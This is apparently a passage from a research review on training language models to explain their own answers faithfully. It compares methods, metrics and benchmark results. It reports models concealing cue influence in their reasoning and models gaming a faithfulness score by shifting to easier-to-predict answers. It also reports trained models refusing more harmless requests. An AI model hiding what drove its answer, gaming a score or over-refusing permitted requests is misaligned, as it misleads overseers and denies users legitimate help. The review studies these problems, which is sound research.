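Before CST, larger models did no better than smaller ones. On cues that weren't in the training data, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B-A22B both had a G-mean of 35%, which CST raised to 61% for the small model and 70% for the large one. The middle-sized model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reported real influences more often than the largest model, but it also reported more false ones.

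### Explanations written after the answer

CST trains reasoning that comes before the answer, so changing the reasoning can change the answer. The score also doesn't test whether the answer depends on the reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trains for that dependence. On arithmetic problems with hints planted in the prompt, its methods made answers rely more on the written reasoning and less on the hints.

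In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) reward explanations that come after the answer. They insert a random word or a user's opinion into a question and record whether the model's answer changes. The model then explains its answer to the altered question. The reward is 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and the insertion changed the answer, or if neither is true. Otherwise, it is 0. The training loss covers only the explanation.

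Rewarding mentions needs no simulator, but checking for a mention is a cruder test than checking a prediction. In one of Hase and Potts's examples, Qwen3-235B-A22B changes its answer to a question about arson because a professor supposedly favors the other option. Its original reasoning discusses the professor at length, then presents the answer as its own legal conclusion. A reward for mentions could count this reasoning as disclosure, even though the reasoning would mislead a simulator.

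Cheah and colleagues measure success by the correlation between an insertion's influence on the model's answer and its mention in the explanation. For inserted random words, the correlation rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. In a balanced test, a model would score 0.54 if it mentioned 77% of the insertions that changed its answer and 23% of the others. For inserted user opinions, they report 0.664 and 0.607. They report the same two figures for a separate experiment in which the models only had to answer yes or no when asked whether the insertion had changed their answer, so one pair may be an error.

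In that separate experiment, supervised fine-tuning taught the models to detect an influence, but they still didn't mention it when explaining their answers. Reinforcement learning got them to mention it. However, the researchers had recorded, before training began, which insertions changed the answer, so if the model's answers shifted during training, the reward could favor explanations that were accurate only for the original model.

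## What happens if the model's answers change during training?

Training a model to explain its answers also changes some of those answers, because the same parameters produce both. For methods that train on a record of the model's answers, the simplest approach is to collect the record once, before training. The finished model's explanations could then match its old answers instead of its current ones. EC-finetuning doesn't have this problem because it never records the model's own answers to follow-up questions.

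Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that it is often unnecessary to spend time and money collecting new answers as the model changes. They trained models on a fixed record of old answers, yet where old and new answers differed, the explanations usually fit the new ones.

### Labels from a removed cue

The team built its training data from Qwen3-8B's own answers:

1. Ask the model a question that contains a cue, such as the line "Hint: A", and record its answer.
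2. Delete the cue, ask again and record the second answer.
3. Turn the two answers into a one-sentence label. If they are A and then B, the label is that the response would change to B.
4. Show the model the question with the cue, ask how its answer would change without it, and train it to reply with the label.

As in Counterfactual Simulation Training, the follow-up question is the one without the cue. But here the model explains itself by directly predicting its answer to that question, without writing out any reasoning first.

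The training loss includes a penalty for changed behavior:

loss = −(average of log p(label | question about the cue)) + λ × (average of KL(p₀ ‖ p))

The first term falls as the correct labels become more likely. In the second, p₀ stands for the original model's probabilities for each possible answer and p for the current model's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart they are:

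KL(p₀ ‖ p) = sum over answers y of p₀(y) × log[p₀(y) ÷ p(y)]

The penalty is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. Its weight λ was 1 in the main experiments and 0 in the comparison without a penalty.

The penalty limits drift but can't eliminate it, because flipping a near tie barely increases the penalty. In an invented example, the original model gives A a probability of 55% and B 45% when there is a hint for A, and it answers B without the hint. If training changes the probabilities with the hint to 45% and 55%, the KL term is only about 0.02, but the model's more likely answer is now B with or without the hint, so the old label, "would change to B", is false.

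Guo and colleagues illustrate their finding with the same pattern of answers. Before training, the model answers A with the hint and B without it. After training, it answers B in both cases. The trained model explains that its answer would stay B with or without the hint, which is true of the trained model but false of the original.

To measure how often this happens, the researchers scored each explanation twice on questions held out of training, once against a label built from the original model's answers and once against a label built from the trained model's answers. An explanation matches a label only if it is right about both whether the answer changes and what the answer would be without the cue.

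### Old answers or new ones

They ran the test on three tasks. AITA is named after a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The last column covers only the held-out questions on which the two labels differ.

| Task | Cue | Possible answers | Explanation fits the current model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint-MMLU | A suggested answer to an exam question | Four options | 79% |
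| AITA | An instruction to judge "the person" in a Reddit post | At fault or not | 82% |
| Refusals | A description of the user's role, such as a sex-education teacher | Refuse or comply | 63% |

Across all held-out Hint-MMLU questions, about 88% of explanations matched the current model and 78.5% matched the original. The gap can come only from questions where the two models' labels differ. If every explanation on those questions matched one label or the other, the labels differed on about one question in six, and the original labels were still correct for the rest.

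The refusal result is the weakest. The task is also harder, because the model writes a full response that another language model then classifies as a refusal or not. The stated role also rarely changed whether the model complied or refused. One label was so rare in the data that the trained model never learned to give it.

Without the penalty, explanations instead fit the original model better than the current one on all three tasks. The answers also changed much more. On Hint-MMLU, the model's answers with and without the hint both matched the original model's on about 54% of questions during training, compared with 86% with the penalty.

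The trained model's answers may have been easier to predict than the original model's. To check, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on labels built from the trained model's answers. The copy matched those labels 78.5% of the time, no better than the trained model had matched labels built from the original model's answers. The trained model scored 88% on its own answers, so it had some advantage in describing itself, though whether this amounts to privileged access is a separate question. The main result also held for four other models, including Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b.

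### Which one moved?

When an explanation matches a new answer, either one could have changed to fit the other. Training on explanations might have shifted the answers toward what the model had learned to report. The explanations and answers would still agree, but developers also want a model to report changes caused by other training.

To test this, the researchers changed the model's answers during training. They invented multiple-choice questions about nonsense science, such as which label the "Lomar schema" gives to a crystal, and trained the model to pick particular options. They also trained it on the usual Hint-MMLU explanations, but not on any explanations for the nonsense questions. The model still correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint on 90.5% of the nonsense questions it was trained on, and on 79.8% of new ones. On the new ones, the model tends to follow the hint, so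 the hard part is stating which option it would have picked without it, and those picks are close to random. A model without the nonsense training could predict these answers only at chance level.

More realistic training data gave the same result. The team mixed explanation training with real chat logs, unusually warm replies, web text or blunt refusals. Each time, the model's answers shifted, and its explanations fit the shifted answers better than the original ones. Perez, Turpin, Evans and their co-authors (2024) had seen a similar effect on simpler, artificial tasks. They trained GPT-4o to predict its own behavior, then changed that behavior with further fine-tuning. Its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time.

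### Evidence from inside the model

One possible reason is that the model computes its explanation partly from the same internal numbers as its answer. Guo and colleagues tested this with activation patching, which copies numbers from a model's run on one prompt into its run on another. They paired questions that had the same hint but different explanations. Removing the hint would change the answer to one question but not the other. For each layer of the network and each position in the text, they measured how far the copied numbers moved the answer toward the other prompt's answer, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a complete switch). They did the same for the explanation.

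Copies that moved the answer also tended to move the explanation. Across layers and positions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.89 for the model trained with the penalty, 0.527 for the one trained without it and 0.20 for the untrained model.

This is good evidence that training linked the explanation to the answer, but the 0.89 covers only the answer the model gives with the hint. The explanation must also state the answer the model gives without it. For that answer, the effects were about half as large, and they correlated with the explanation only when the researchers copied in one direction, which they can't explain.

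### How wrong can the labels be?

Guo and colleagues hypothesize that explanations follow the current model as long as the training labels stay mostly true of it. They first varied the penalty weight λ across five orders of magnitude. Explanations began to fit the current model better than the original model at a weight of only about 0.005, and the drift in answers also fell sharply at that weight. Larger weights made little further difference.

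But a stronger penalty keeps the model close to its old answers and to the labels built from them, so this test can't show which of the two matters. To separate them, the team rebuilt the labels from the current model's answers at every training step and made a fixed share of them wrong. When at least 70% of the labels were correct, the explanations fit the current model better than they fit the original. When 60% or fewer were correct, the explanations fit neither model. The answers had drifted about equally far from the original model's in every version, so correct labels seem to matter more than staying close to the original.

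The labels can even come from another model. The researchers replaced Qwen's labels with ones built from the answers of Llama-3.1-8B, which gives the same answer as Qwen on only 53% of questions. The penalty still discouraged Qwen from changing its original answers. After training, the model's explanations fit its own behavior better than they fit either original model's, but they matched its answers only 69% of the time, compared with 88% when the labels came from Qwen.

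These two results are hard to reconcile, because if training needs labels that are about 70% right, it should have failed with labels that started out 53% right. One possible reason is that the errors in Llama's labels are systematic, since the labels correctly describe a similar model, while the deliberate errors were random. The noise test also used five times the usual learning rate, because at the usual rate even very noisy labels did little damage. The 70% threshold is therefore specific to one model, task and training setup.

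The learning rate also produced the clearest evidence against the hypothesis. The team tried six rates between 0.000005 and 0.0001. Higher rates moved the model's answers further from the ones used to make the labels, which should have weakened the link between its explanations and its current answers. Instead, the explanations fit the current model better than the original by a margin that grew with the learning rate, starting from no difference at the lowest rate. Guo and colleagues call this an open problem. At high rates, the explanations became less accurate about both versions of the model, and the margin grew because accuracy about the original fell faster.

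The effect also depends on how many parameters training can change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added parameters, whose number is set by the rank. Answers drifted less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, so the labels stayed more accurate, yet the effect was absent at ranks up to 80 and appeared only at 96. Many projects use far lower ranks. Hase and Potts, for example, used 32, so a developer who copies their setup can't assume that explanations trained on fixed labels will still match the model's answers as those answers change.

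Guo and colleagues wrote in an earlier abstract, listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, that the effect occurs "only when" the labels stay sufficiently similar to the model's behavior. Their later abstract drops the "only", which fits the learning-rate result better.

### When to collect answers again

For training, a fixed record of answers is probably good enough if a penalty keeps the model close to it and the fine-tuning isn't low-rank. Developers can check by asking a sample of the questions again, with and without the cue, and counting how many of the old labels are still true. If a third or more have become false, the noise test suggests collecting new answers. New answers may also be worth collecting when developers want the most accurate explanations possible. Guo and colleagues show that explanations can follow the current model without new labels, but new labels might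 still work better.

Testing always requires new answers from the model being tested. The same Hint-MMLU model scores 88% against its current answers and 78.5% against its old ones, so testing against the old answers would make its explanations look worse than they are. For the model trained without the penalty, it would make them look better than they are, which is the more dangerous mistake.

The cost of collecting new answers varies a lot. In Hint-MMLU, each label takes two one-letter answers. Karvonen and colleagues explain more varied behavior, and their full investigation of one case takes 5 to 15 prompt edits, with repeated sampling after each, and costs about $1–2. To save money on training data, they run fewer experiments per case, and they found that another investigator model can do the work for less than a tenth of the price. Repeating thousands of investigations each time the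 model changes would still be expensive.

Cheah and colleagues argue that faithfulness labels can't be reused across training steps, because the right label depends on what the model currently does. The Hint-MMLU results suggest that this claim is too strong. It's also unclear how far they follow the principle themselves. Their outline has the current model answer both versions of each question at every step, but they built their dataset in advance.

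Other methods collect new answers throughout training. Hase and Potts's Counterfactual Simulation Training samples them again before each round, and *Self-CTRL* does so at every update. Both also try to keep answers stable. Counterfactual Simulation Training adds the model's own responses to follow-up questions for 80% of the examples with cues and 20% of the generic ones. In the coin experiment, *Self-CTRL* penalizes the model if flips it wrote before reinforcement learning become less likely. Fresh answers keep the labels correct, but they don't stop a model from raising its score by switching to answers that are easier to predict, as happened on two of Hase and Potts's datasets.

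## What does consistency training cost in task accuracy?

Chen and colleagues found that EC-finetuning made the model slightly more accurate on average than ordinary fine-tuning on the same datasets. Any training that changes a model's answers may make some of them wrong, and this risk seems especially high for EC-finetuning because its training answers must agree with an explanation even if the explanation is false.

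| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | EC-finetuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 73.1 | 74.4 | +1.3 ± 2.3 |
| MedQA-Diff | 52.9 | 56.6 | +3.7 ± 3.3 |
| MedQA-Sim | 53.1 | 55.1 | +2.0 ± 3.1 |
| MedMCQA | 45.5 | 49.2 | +3.7 ± 3.0 |
| Average, training datasets | 56.1 | 58.8 | +2.7 ± 1.5 |
| BoolQ | 56.1 | 62.9 | +6.8 ± 3.3 |
| Natural Questions | 60.8 | 68.8 | +8.0 ± 3.2 |
| MS-Marco | 60.0 | 68.7 | +8.7 ± 3.1 |
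| OpenBookQA | 78.9 | 74.9 | −4.0 ± 2.8 |
| MMLU-Medical | 71.4 | 68.7 | −2.7 ± 3.0 |
| PubMedQA | 59.3 | 61.1 | +1.8 ± 3.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 79.2 | 76.3 | −2.9 ± 2.7 |
| Average, unseen datasets | 66.5 | 68.8 | +2.2 ± 1.2 |

Scores are percentages of correct answers. The ± figures are standard errors based on the preprint by Chen and colleagues, as in the table of consistency scores.

Both averages rose by a little less than two standard errors, so the overall improvement is plausible but not certain. Accuracy fell on three of the seven unseen datasets, by about 1.4 standard errors on OpenBookQA and about one on each of the other two, so chance could explain any of these falls. Accuracy rose by 2.1 to 2.8 standard errors on BoolQ, Natural Questions and MS-Marco.

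The differences between datasets are probably not due to chance, though. If training had the same effect on all seven unseen datasets, differences this large would occur only about once in 500 tries. The three large rises came on general factual questions where the comparison model scored 56–61%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. The three falls came on the datasets where the comparison model scored highest, so a developer whose model already does well on a task can't count on the average improvement.

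### Knowledge from stronger models, or harm from false answers

LLaMA-2 may have gained accuracy because its extra training data came from GPT-4 and Claude-2, which have far more knowledge. In the single-model variant, where LLaMA-2 generates its own data, consistency on StrategyQA rose but accuracy fell by 5.4%, which gives some support to this explanation.

Chen and colleagues don't say whether the 5.4% fall is relative or in percentage points. If the comparison model again scored 73.1, accuracy would drop to about 69.2 (a loss of 3.9 points) if the fall is relative, or to 67.7 if it is in percentage points. They describe their other accuracy changes as relative, so this one is perhaps more likely to be relative too. If the standard error is about the same as in the main experiment, the loss is 1.7 standard errors if the fall is relative and 2.3 if it is in percentage points.

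When GPT-4 and Claude-2 wrote the data, accuracy on the same dataset rose by 1.3 points. We would expect this contrast if LLaMA-2 gained knowledge from the stronger models, but the results across datasets fit that explanation less well. Most of the initial training questions were medical, so LLaMA-2 should have gained mainly medical knowledge, yet its accuracy fell on MMLU-Medical and barely rose on PubMedQA. The big gains came on general questions, which made up less than a quarter of the initial training set.

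Practice with the question format might explain those gains better. GPT-4 was prompted to generate yes-or-no questions for StrategyQA, and all seven unseen datasets use that format. A shift toward one answer could also raise accuracy. If 65% of a dataset's correct answers were yes, a model that moved from random guessing to always answering yes would improve from 50% to 65% without learning anything about the subject. As with the consistency scores, this can't be checked because no figures on the share of yes answers are available.

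Accuracy may also have fallen in the single-model variant because LLaMA-2 trained on false statements. The instruction to follow even false explanations would have produced some, and a weaker model writing the examples will add more mistakes of its own. False explanations may be fairly common. At least four of the ten worked examples in Claude-2's prompt contain a false claim, although only the one about chopsticks leads to a wrong final answer. The researchers may have chosen these examples to teach the instruction, so they are a poor guide to how often it causes errors.

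Consistency training could teach a model both knowledge and falsehoods, with the knowledge having the larger effect on accuracy only when a strong model writes the data. Researchers could separate the two effects by keeping the follow-up questions fixed while varying which of two models answers them and whether that model sees the initial explanation. Two of the four combinations resemble experiments that Chen and colleagues ran on StrategyQA.

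| Who writes the training answers | Sees the initial explanation | Doesn't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-2 | +1.3 points | no result |
| LLaMA-2 | −3.9 or −5.4 points | no result |

If LLaMA-2 lost no accuracy after training on answers it wrote freely, the instruction to follow the explanation would be the likely cause of the drop in accuracy. If it lost just as much, the cause would be something else, such as the quality of its writing. In the right-hand column, no answer has to follow a false explanation, so the difference between the two rows would measure what Claude-2's knowledge adds. The existing results can't separate these effects because LLaMA-2 also wrote its own follow-up questions, so two things changed at once.

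### Are consistent answers more often correct?

Chen and colleagues found no correlation (0.001) between gains in consistency and gains in accuracy across the 11 datasets. Across individual questions in the same dataset, however, consistency and correctness had a weak positive correlation, which rose from 0.099 to 0.185 with EC-finetuning.

The first figure shows the effect of training. Consistency rose by roughly three points on most datasets, while accuracy rose on some and fell on others. The second figure shows how a single model does on easy and hard questions. The model tends to be both correct and consistent on subjects it knows, and this can be true whether or not training makes it more accurate.

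Chen and colleagues interpret the correlation of 0.001 as a sign that their method improves something different from what ordinary fine-tuning improves. The evidence for this is weak. With only 11 datasets, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.6. Nine of the 11 gains in consistency on related questions are also between 2.7 and 4.5 points, so the correlation depends heavily on the other two datasets.

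The correlation across questions is too weak to be very useful in practice. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.099 means that a randomly chosen right answer has a more consistent explanation than a randomly chosen wrong answer from the same dataset about 56% of the time. A correlation of 0.185 raises this to about 61%. Chen and colleagues suggest using consistency to judge how far to trust an answer, but that would require asking several follow-up questions about every answer to get a signal only slightly better than chance.

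The correlation rose because consistency improved more on right answers (5.7%) than on wrong ones (1.2%). Those figures come from the paper's text. Its table gives averages of 5.8% and 0.8%, but the individual dataset figures average 5.6% and 1.2%, which is closer to the text. This difference between right and wrong answers is mild evidence against the worry about falsehoods in the main experiment. If training had mainly taught LLaMA-2 to be consistently wrong, consistency should have risen on wrong answers too, and it hardly did.

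### Small losses in the later methods

Hase and Potts found that Counterfactual Simulation Training usually lowers accuracy by one or two points on questions without planted cues. Nothing in the method rewards correct answers, so a small loss isn't surprising.

They also checked whether training damages general reasoning. After gpt-oss-120b trained on ARC science questions, its accuracy on that dataset stayed at 98.5%. On 1,000 harder science and engineering questions from another benchmark, its accuracy went from 90.2% to 90.1%. They chose those questions because step-by-step reasoning had raised another model's score on them by 20 points, so serious damage to reasoning should have lowered accuracy noticeably. With 1,000 questions, the test could still miss a loss of a point or two.

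Accuracy without cues is an incomplete measure of how training affects performance. In the training data, 80% of the cues point to the wrong answer, so a model that follows cues more often will make more mistakes when a cue is present, even if it reports the cues honestly. Hase and Potts found that their chosen reward of 5 for helpful reasoning kept the influence of cues roughly constant in large models, and that a lower value could even reduce it. Training also made the model worse at rewriting its own reasoning, which a multiple-choice test would not have revealed. Hase and Potts therefore use an untrained copy for the rewriting.

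In *Self-CTRL*, accuracy on MMLU stayed within about two points of the original 62%. But the test had only 200 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points. The result rules out a collapse in accuracy but provides little evidence about small losses.

The clearer drawback is that the trained models refused more harmless requests. The researchers gave each model 300 such requests from real chat logs. The original model refused 1% of them, compared with 3% after explanation training, 7% after mixed training and 10% after behavior training. The researchers call the increase to 10% a small shift, but it is a rise from about three refusals to about 30.

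Behavior training cut HarmBench failures from 15% to 0.5% but also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Whether this is worthwhile depends on who uses the model. If a service received 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, then at the measured rates behavior training would prevent about 14 harmful answers and cause about 890 extra refusals of harmless requests. That could be a poor trade for a public chatbot whose users mostly ask ordinary questions, unless the harmful answers are very dangerous.

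*Self-CTRL* also notes that training a model to be easy to explain may discourage strategies that work well but are hard to put into words. The paper's tests would probably miss this effect because MMLU questions and chat requests are unlikely to depend much on such strategies.

Guo and colleagues tested two versions of Qwen3-8B on a broader set of benchmarks. One learned to explain the effect of planted hints while also training on chat logs, and the other learned to explain its refusals while also training on web text. The table shows percent accuracy on five of the benchmarks.

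| Benchmark | Before training | Hints and chat logs | Refusals and web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 73.0 | 72.3 | 72.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.3 | 85.6 | 82.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 54.5 | 54.8 | 47.8 |
| Winogrande (resolving pronouns) | 68.1 | 71.4 | 72.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 55.5 | 57.8 | 55.8 |

Guo and colleagues call the losses mild overall, which is fair for the first model, but the second lost almost five points in mathematics and almost seven on TruthfulQA. Training on raw web text might have caused those losses by itself. No model in the comparison was trained only on web text or only on explanations, so the effect of explanation training on accuracy remains unknown.

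The first model's MMLU score is also less reassuring than it looks. The hint experiment takes its questions from the MMLU test set and trains on nine-tenths of them, with a penalty for changing the original answers, so the training discouraged a lower MMLU score. GSM8K is a fairer test, and the first model lost 1.7 points on it.

### Rewarding correct answers and penalizing changed ones

Hase and Potts suspect that adding a reward for correct answers would easily remove their loss of one or two points of accuracy, but they haven't tested it. The idea is simple for questions without cues, but the two rewards would interact on questions with them. Since most cues point to the wrong answer, a reward for correctness would teach the model to ignore them. That is desirable, but it would leave fewer cases in which a cue changes the answer, and the model needs those cases to learn to report a cue's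 influence.

The simplest correctness signal for EC-finetuning would be a filter that checks each initial explanation against a reliable source and discards the false ones before GPT-4 writes any questions. Akyürek and her co-authors raised accuracy with a similar check based on the model's own estimates. Neither a filter nor a reward helps with questions that have no agreed answer, such as moral dilemmas.

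A penalty for changed behavior doesn't require knowing the correct answers, because it only compares the model with an earlier version. It therefore preserves old mistakes along with correct answers. But it limits how far accuracy can fall, since accuracy can only drop on questions where the answer changes. In the hint experiment by Guo and colleagues, the penalty raised the share of questions with unchanged answers from 54% to 86%, so accuracy could have fallen by at most 14 points with the penalty and 46 without it. The real losses were probably far smaller, since almost all the answers that changed without the penalty were to questions that included a hint.

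Such a penalty suits explanation training, where the answers are supposed to stay fixed. It would work against the changes developers want in behavior training, and in EC-finetuning when the model has to change its answers to become consistent. Developers can still apply the penalty to unrelated questions, or mix in ordinary training data to preserve other skills.

*Self-CTRL* takes the second approach during behavior training, adding examples of ordinary instruction-following to its reward for engaging with requests. Refusals of harmless requests still rose, perhaps because that reward doesn't prevent them when the model's stated rule is too broad. A more direct solution would be to reward the model for answering requests that people have already judged harmless, regardless of its stated rule.

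## Does the improvement reach kinds of question not used in training?

Better explanations usually carry over to new subjects and to similar cues, but much less reliably to different kinds of question. Suppose a model has learned to explain itself on MMLU exam questions that contain a planted cue, such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion. Developers could then test it at increasing distances from that training:

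- on a new dataset, by planting the same cue in a medical exam question
- with a new cue, such as an answer that the user got from a ouija board
- with a new type of follow-up question, which changes the facts of the case and involves no cue
- on naturally occurring behavior, where nobody planted anything and the cause is unknown at the start

EC-finetuning's seven unseen datasets mostly test the easiest of these.

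### New datasets and new cues

Hase and Potts trained gpt-oss-20b on cued MMLU questions with Counterfactual Simulation Training, then tested it on three other datasets. The scores are G-means, which are high only if the simulator identifies the answers that a cue changed without flagging the others.

| Dataset | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (used in training) | 51.0 | 79.1 | +28.1 |
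| ARC (science) | 54.7 | 89.8 | +35.1 |
| ETHICS (everyday moral judgments) | 35.8 | 63.6 | +27.8 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 24.7 | 71.8 | +47.1 |

Consistency improved about as much on the unseen datasets as on MMLU, or more. This is not very surprising, because a professor's opinion reads the same in a medical question as in a history question, and the model needs no medical knowledge to report that it deferred to the professor.

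Hase and Potts also kept six cues out of training. In one, the user claims that the model gave a certain answer in an earlier call. In others, the user says they remember the answer from school, will lose their job without an explanation of it, or got it from a ouija board. These cues changed gpt-oss-120b's answers on 16% of MMLU questions, compared with 35% for the training cues. The trained model still reached a G-mean of 81% on the new cues, while pure reinforcement learning, without rewritten reasoning, leveled off at about 67%. The new cues differ from the training cues in wording and credibility, but they all suggest an answer, so the same kind of admission works for each.

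Transfer is weaker when the new influence works differently from the one used in training. Cheah and colleagues rewarded models for mentioning an inserted word or opinion only if it had changed their answer. The effect of this training carried over to new datasets, with correlations between influence and mention as high as 0.691. But when Llama-3.1-8B was trained on random inserted words and tested on users' opinions, the correlation was only 0.178. In a balanced test, a model that mentioned 59% of the opinions that changed its answer and 41% of those that didn't would have about this correlation. The researchers read the result as a hint that Llama had learned a general rule connecting influence to disclosure. The evidence is weak because training on opinions didn't help with random words, and Qwen3-8B showed no such transfer in either direction.

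### Cues that argue against an answer

Hase and Potts also trained Qwen3-235B-A22B on four cues that discourage an answer, such as a comment marking one option as incorrect. The G-mean rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues that recommend an answer. The discouraging cues did change 18% of the model's answers.

The model trained on the same four discouraging cues that the researchers used in the test. It learned the training examples perfectly but failed on new questions with those cues, which is a more basic failure than not transferring from one sort of cue to another. The paper's abstract calls this a failure to generalize to discouraging cues, which could wrongly suggest that the model had trained only on recommendations. Hase and Potts point to older evidence that language models handle negation badly, but they haven't tested whether that is the cause.

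### Other types of question

They found no transfer between planted cues and generic follow-up questions either. They trained separate models for the two settings and suggest that training may need a wide variety of data to cover the situations that matter.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tests models more broadly, with nine types of question about their own behavior. In some, the model predicts whether an edit to the prompt would change its answer, or which of three edits is most likely to. In others, it estimates how likely it is to answer correctly, or writes an edit that would change its answer. Even strong models make simple mistakes on these questions. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved a school mathematics problem whose answer is 623. After the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten tries and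 Gemini in all ten, yet both predicted that the statement wouldn't change their answer.

Reinforcement learning on one type of question often made Llama-3.1-8B better at others, though unevenly. With supervised fine-tuning on the same data, the model's skill collapsed outside the question formats it had trained on, and adding reinforcement learning afterwards didn't restore it. Zeng and colleagues also trained models to predict how an edit would affect the rest of a long conversation. This improved Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-20b on the benchmark's short questions but made Qwen3-8B worse.

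Whether the improvement reaches new tasks also depends on the form of the explanation. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* trained a 13-billion-parameter model to name the one word that most influenced its judgment of a text's sentiment. An explanation passed if removing the named word changed the model's judgment. The share that passed rose by 11.5 points on sentiment and by roughly half as much, on average, on two tasks the model hadn't trained on (7.2 points on logical entailment and 4.4 on news topics). Training the model to blank out the important word in the text, or to edit the text so that its judgment would reverse, didn't reliably help on new tasks.

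*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports more pessimistic results for predictions of general conduct, such as how often a model would give in to pushback or misuse a tool. Fine-tuning a model on its own record taught it narrow predictions that didn't transfer broadly, and also changed the behavior the model was learning to predict.

### Finding odd behavior in real conversations

Planted cues are convenient because researchers know in advance what might have changed the answer. Karvonen and colleagues built a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to collect cases where they don't. It works in four steps:

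1. The model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. It answers each prompt 30 times for test data and 10 times for training data.
2. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and looks for unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30% of them. It then writes a yes-or-no question that another model can use to detect the behavior in any single answer.
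3. The investigator forms hypotheses about the cause and tests them. For each test, it edits the prompt, collects new answers and measures how often the behavior now occurs.
4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the proposed cause, and the system keeps only the well-supported cases.

In one case, Gemma 3 made a mistake about the range of a random-number function in about 87% of answers. The mistake almost never appeared when the parameters were called "a" and "b", but it still appeared in 57% of answers when they were called "upper" and "lower". When the investigator removed the surrounding animation code, the mistake appeared in 93% of answers, so that code wasn't the cause.

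CHIVE turns such experiments into claims that an edit would change the behavior's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, it labels a claim true only if the measured change was at least 50 points, and false only if it was at most 15. The claim about "a" and "b" is therefore true, and a claim about removing the animation code would be false. The change in the "upper" and "lower" experiment was between 15 and 50 points, so CHIVE can't use it for a claim. False claims are hard to spot because the investigator thought each of those edits was worth trying.

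### Predicting the effect of a named edit

The more successful of two kinds of training shows the model its own conversation and one claim, and trains it to answer yes or no. Qwen3-8B trained on about 37,000 claims from investigations by Opus. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a much larger model, trained on about 40,000 claims from its own investigations of itself, so its improvement can't come from a stronger investigator.

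Both models became much better at judging claims from new investigations, both for WildChat and for conversations from Petri, a tool in which one model plays the user and tries to provoke bad behavior in another. Karvonen and colleagues measured this by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Both trained models came within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations as an outside observer. On a larger set that included claims with vaguer causes, they scored 0.015 and 0.033 higher than it did. A different model with the same training did equally well, so the skill may not depend on privileged access.

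The researchers then tested the models on planted cues, which they hadn't targeted in training. In every test case, the model's answer agreed with the cue, and the model had to say whether it would have answered differently without the cue. Each cell gives the share of real influences the model reported, followed by its false alarms.

| Model and cue | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 as observer |
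|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100%, 100% | 82%, 9% | 67%, 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam cues | 99%, 99% | 83%, 53% | 75%, 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0%, 0% | 11%, 0% | 32%, 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam cues | 19%, 1% | 45%, 1% | 62%, 3% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B nearly always said that the cue had mattered, and the larger model nearly always said that it hadn't. Training helped both, though Qwen3-8B still raised many false alarms on exam questions and the larger model remained too cautious. (Opus has an advantage on the exam questions. Cues that made no difference more often pointed to the correct answer, so a model that knows the subject can guess which ones they were.)

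Supervised fine-tuning transferred better here than in the experiments by Zeng and colleagues. A likely reason is that Karvonen and colleagues put the planted cues into the same yes-or-no format as the training claims, so their model faced new conversations and new causes but not a new type of question about itself. The training claims also covered thousands of different behaviors, which probably helped.

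### Explaining without a named edit

The second kind of training used the same investigations but asked the model why it had behaved as it did. The model learned to write a report that lists the causes, the edits that support each cause and their measured effects, and the hypotheses that failed.

Before training, the models' explanations didn't help any of the five simulators predict the effects of edits. After training, they helped the weakest simulators and misled the strongest. A strong simulator already predicts well from the conversation alone, so a wrong detail in an explanation can change a correct prediction to an incorrect one. Weak simulators have fewer correct predictions to lose. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations generally help, but they studied simpler tasks, such as classifying patients from a table of data.

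Qwen3-8B went wrong by learning to attribute its answer to the user's opinion, a planted cue, whether or not the opinion had changed the answer. After training, it did this in 84% of cases where the opinion had changed the answer and 82% of cases where it hadn't. A copy of the same model trained on yes-or-no claims distinguished these cases well, at 82% and 9%. The larger model fell between the two, at 61% and 31%.

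Karvonen and colleagues think these tests may understate what the models learned. The training conversations were long and contained several possible causes, whereas the cued questions are short and contain one obvious candidate. Long conversations also make it hard for an explanation to address the exact edit that a simulator must judge.

### Why volunteering the cause is harder

A yes-or-no claim names the part of the prompt that might matter, so the model only has to judge that part. To volunteer an explanation, it must choose among all the possible causes, and small errors in judgment add up. Suppose a behavior has ten plausible causes, of which one is real, and a model judges each of them correctly 80% of the time. On average, it will accept the real cause 0.8 times and 1.8 false ones. If it then names one of the causes it accepted at random, it will be right only about 36% of the time.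 (This assumes that its errors are independent and that it can't tell its better guesses from its worse ones.)

Thinking of the right cause may be the easier part. Karvonen and colleagues described four odd behaviors to two older Claude models without revealing the causes that other researchers had found with interpretability tools. For each behavior, both models included the published cause in their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Developers could therefore have a model list several possible causes, then use a trained predictor to judge each one. But testing the edits directly is more reliable when developers can run the model again.

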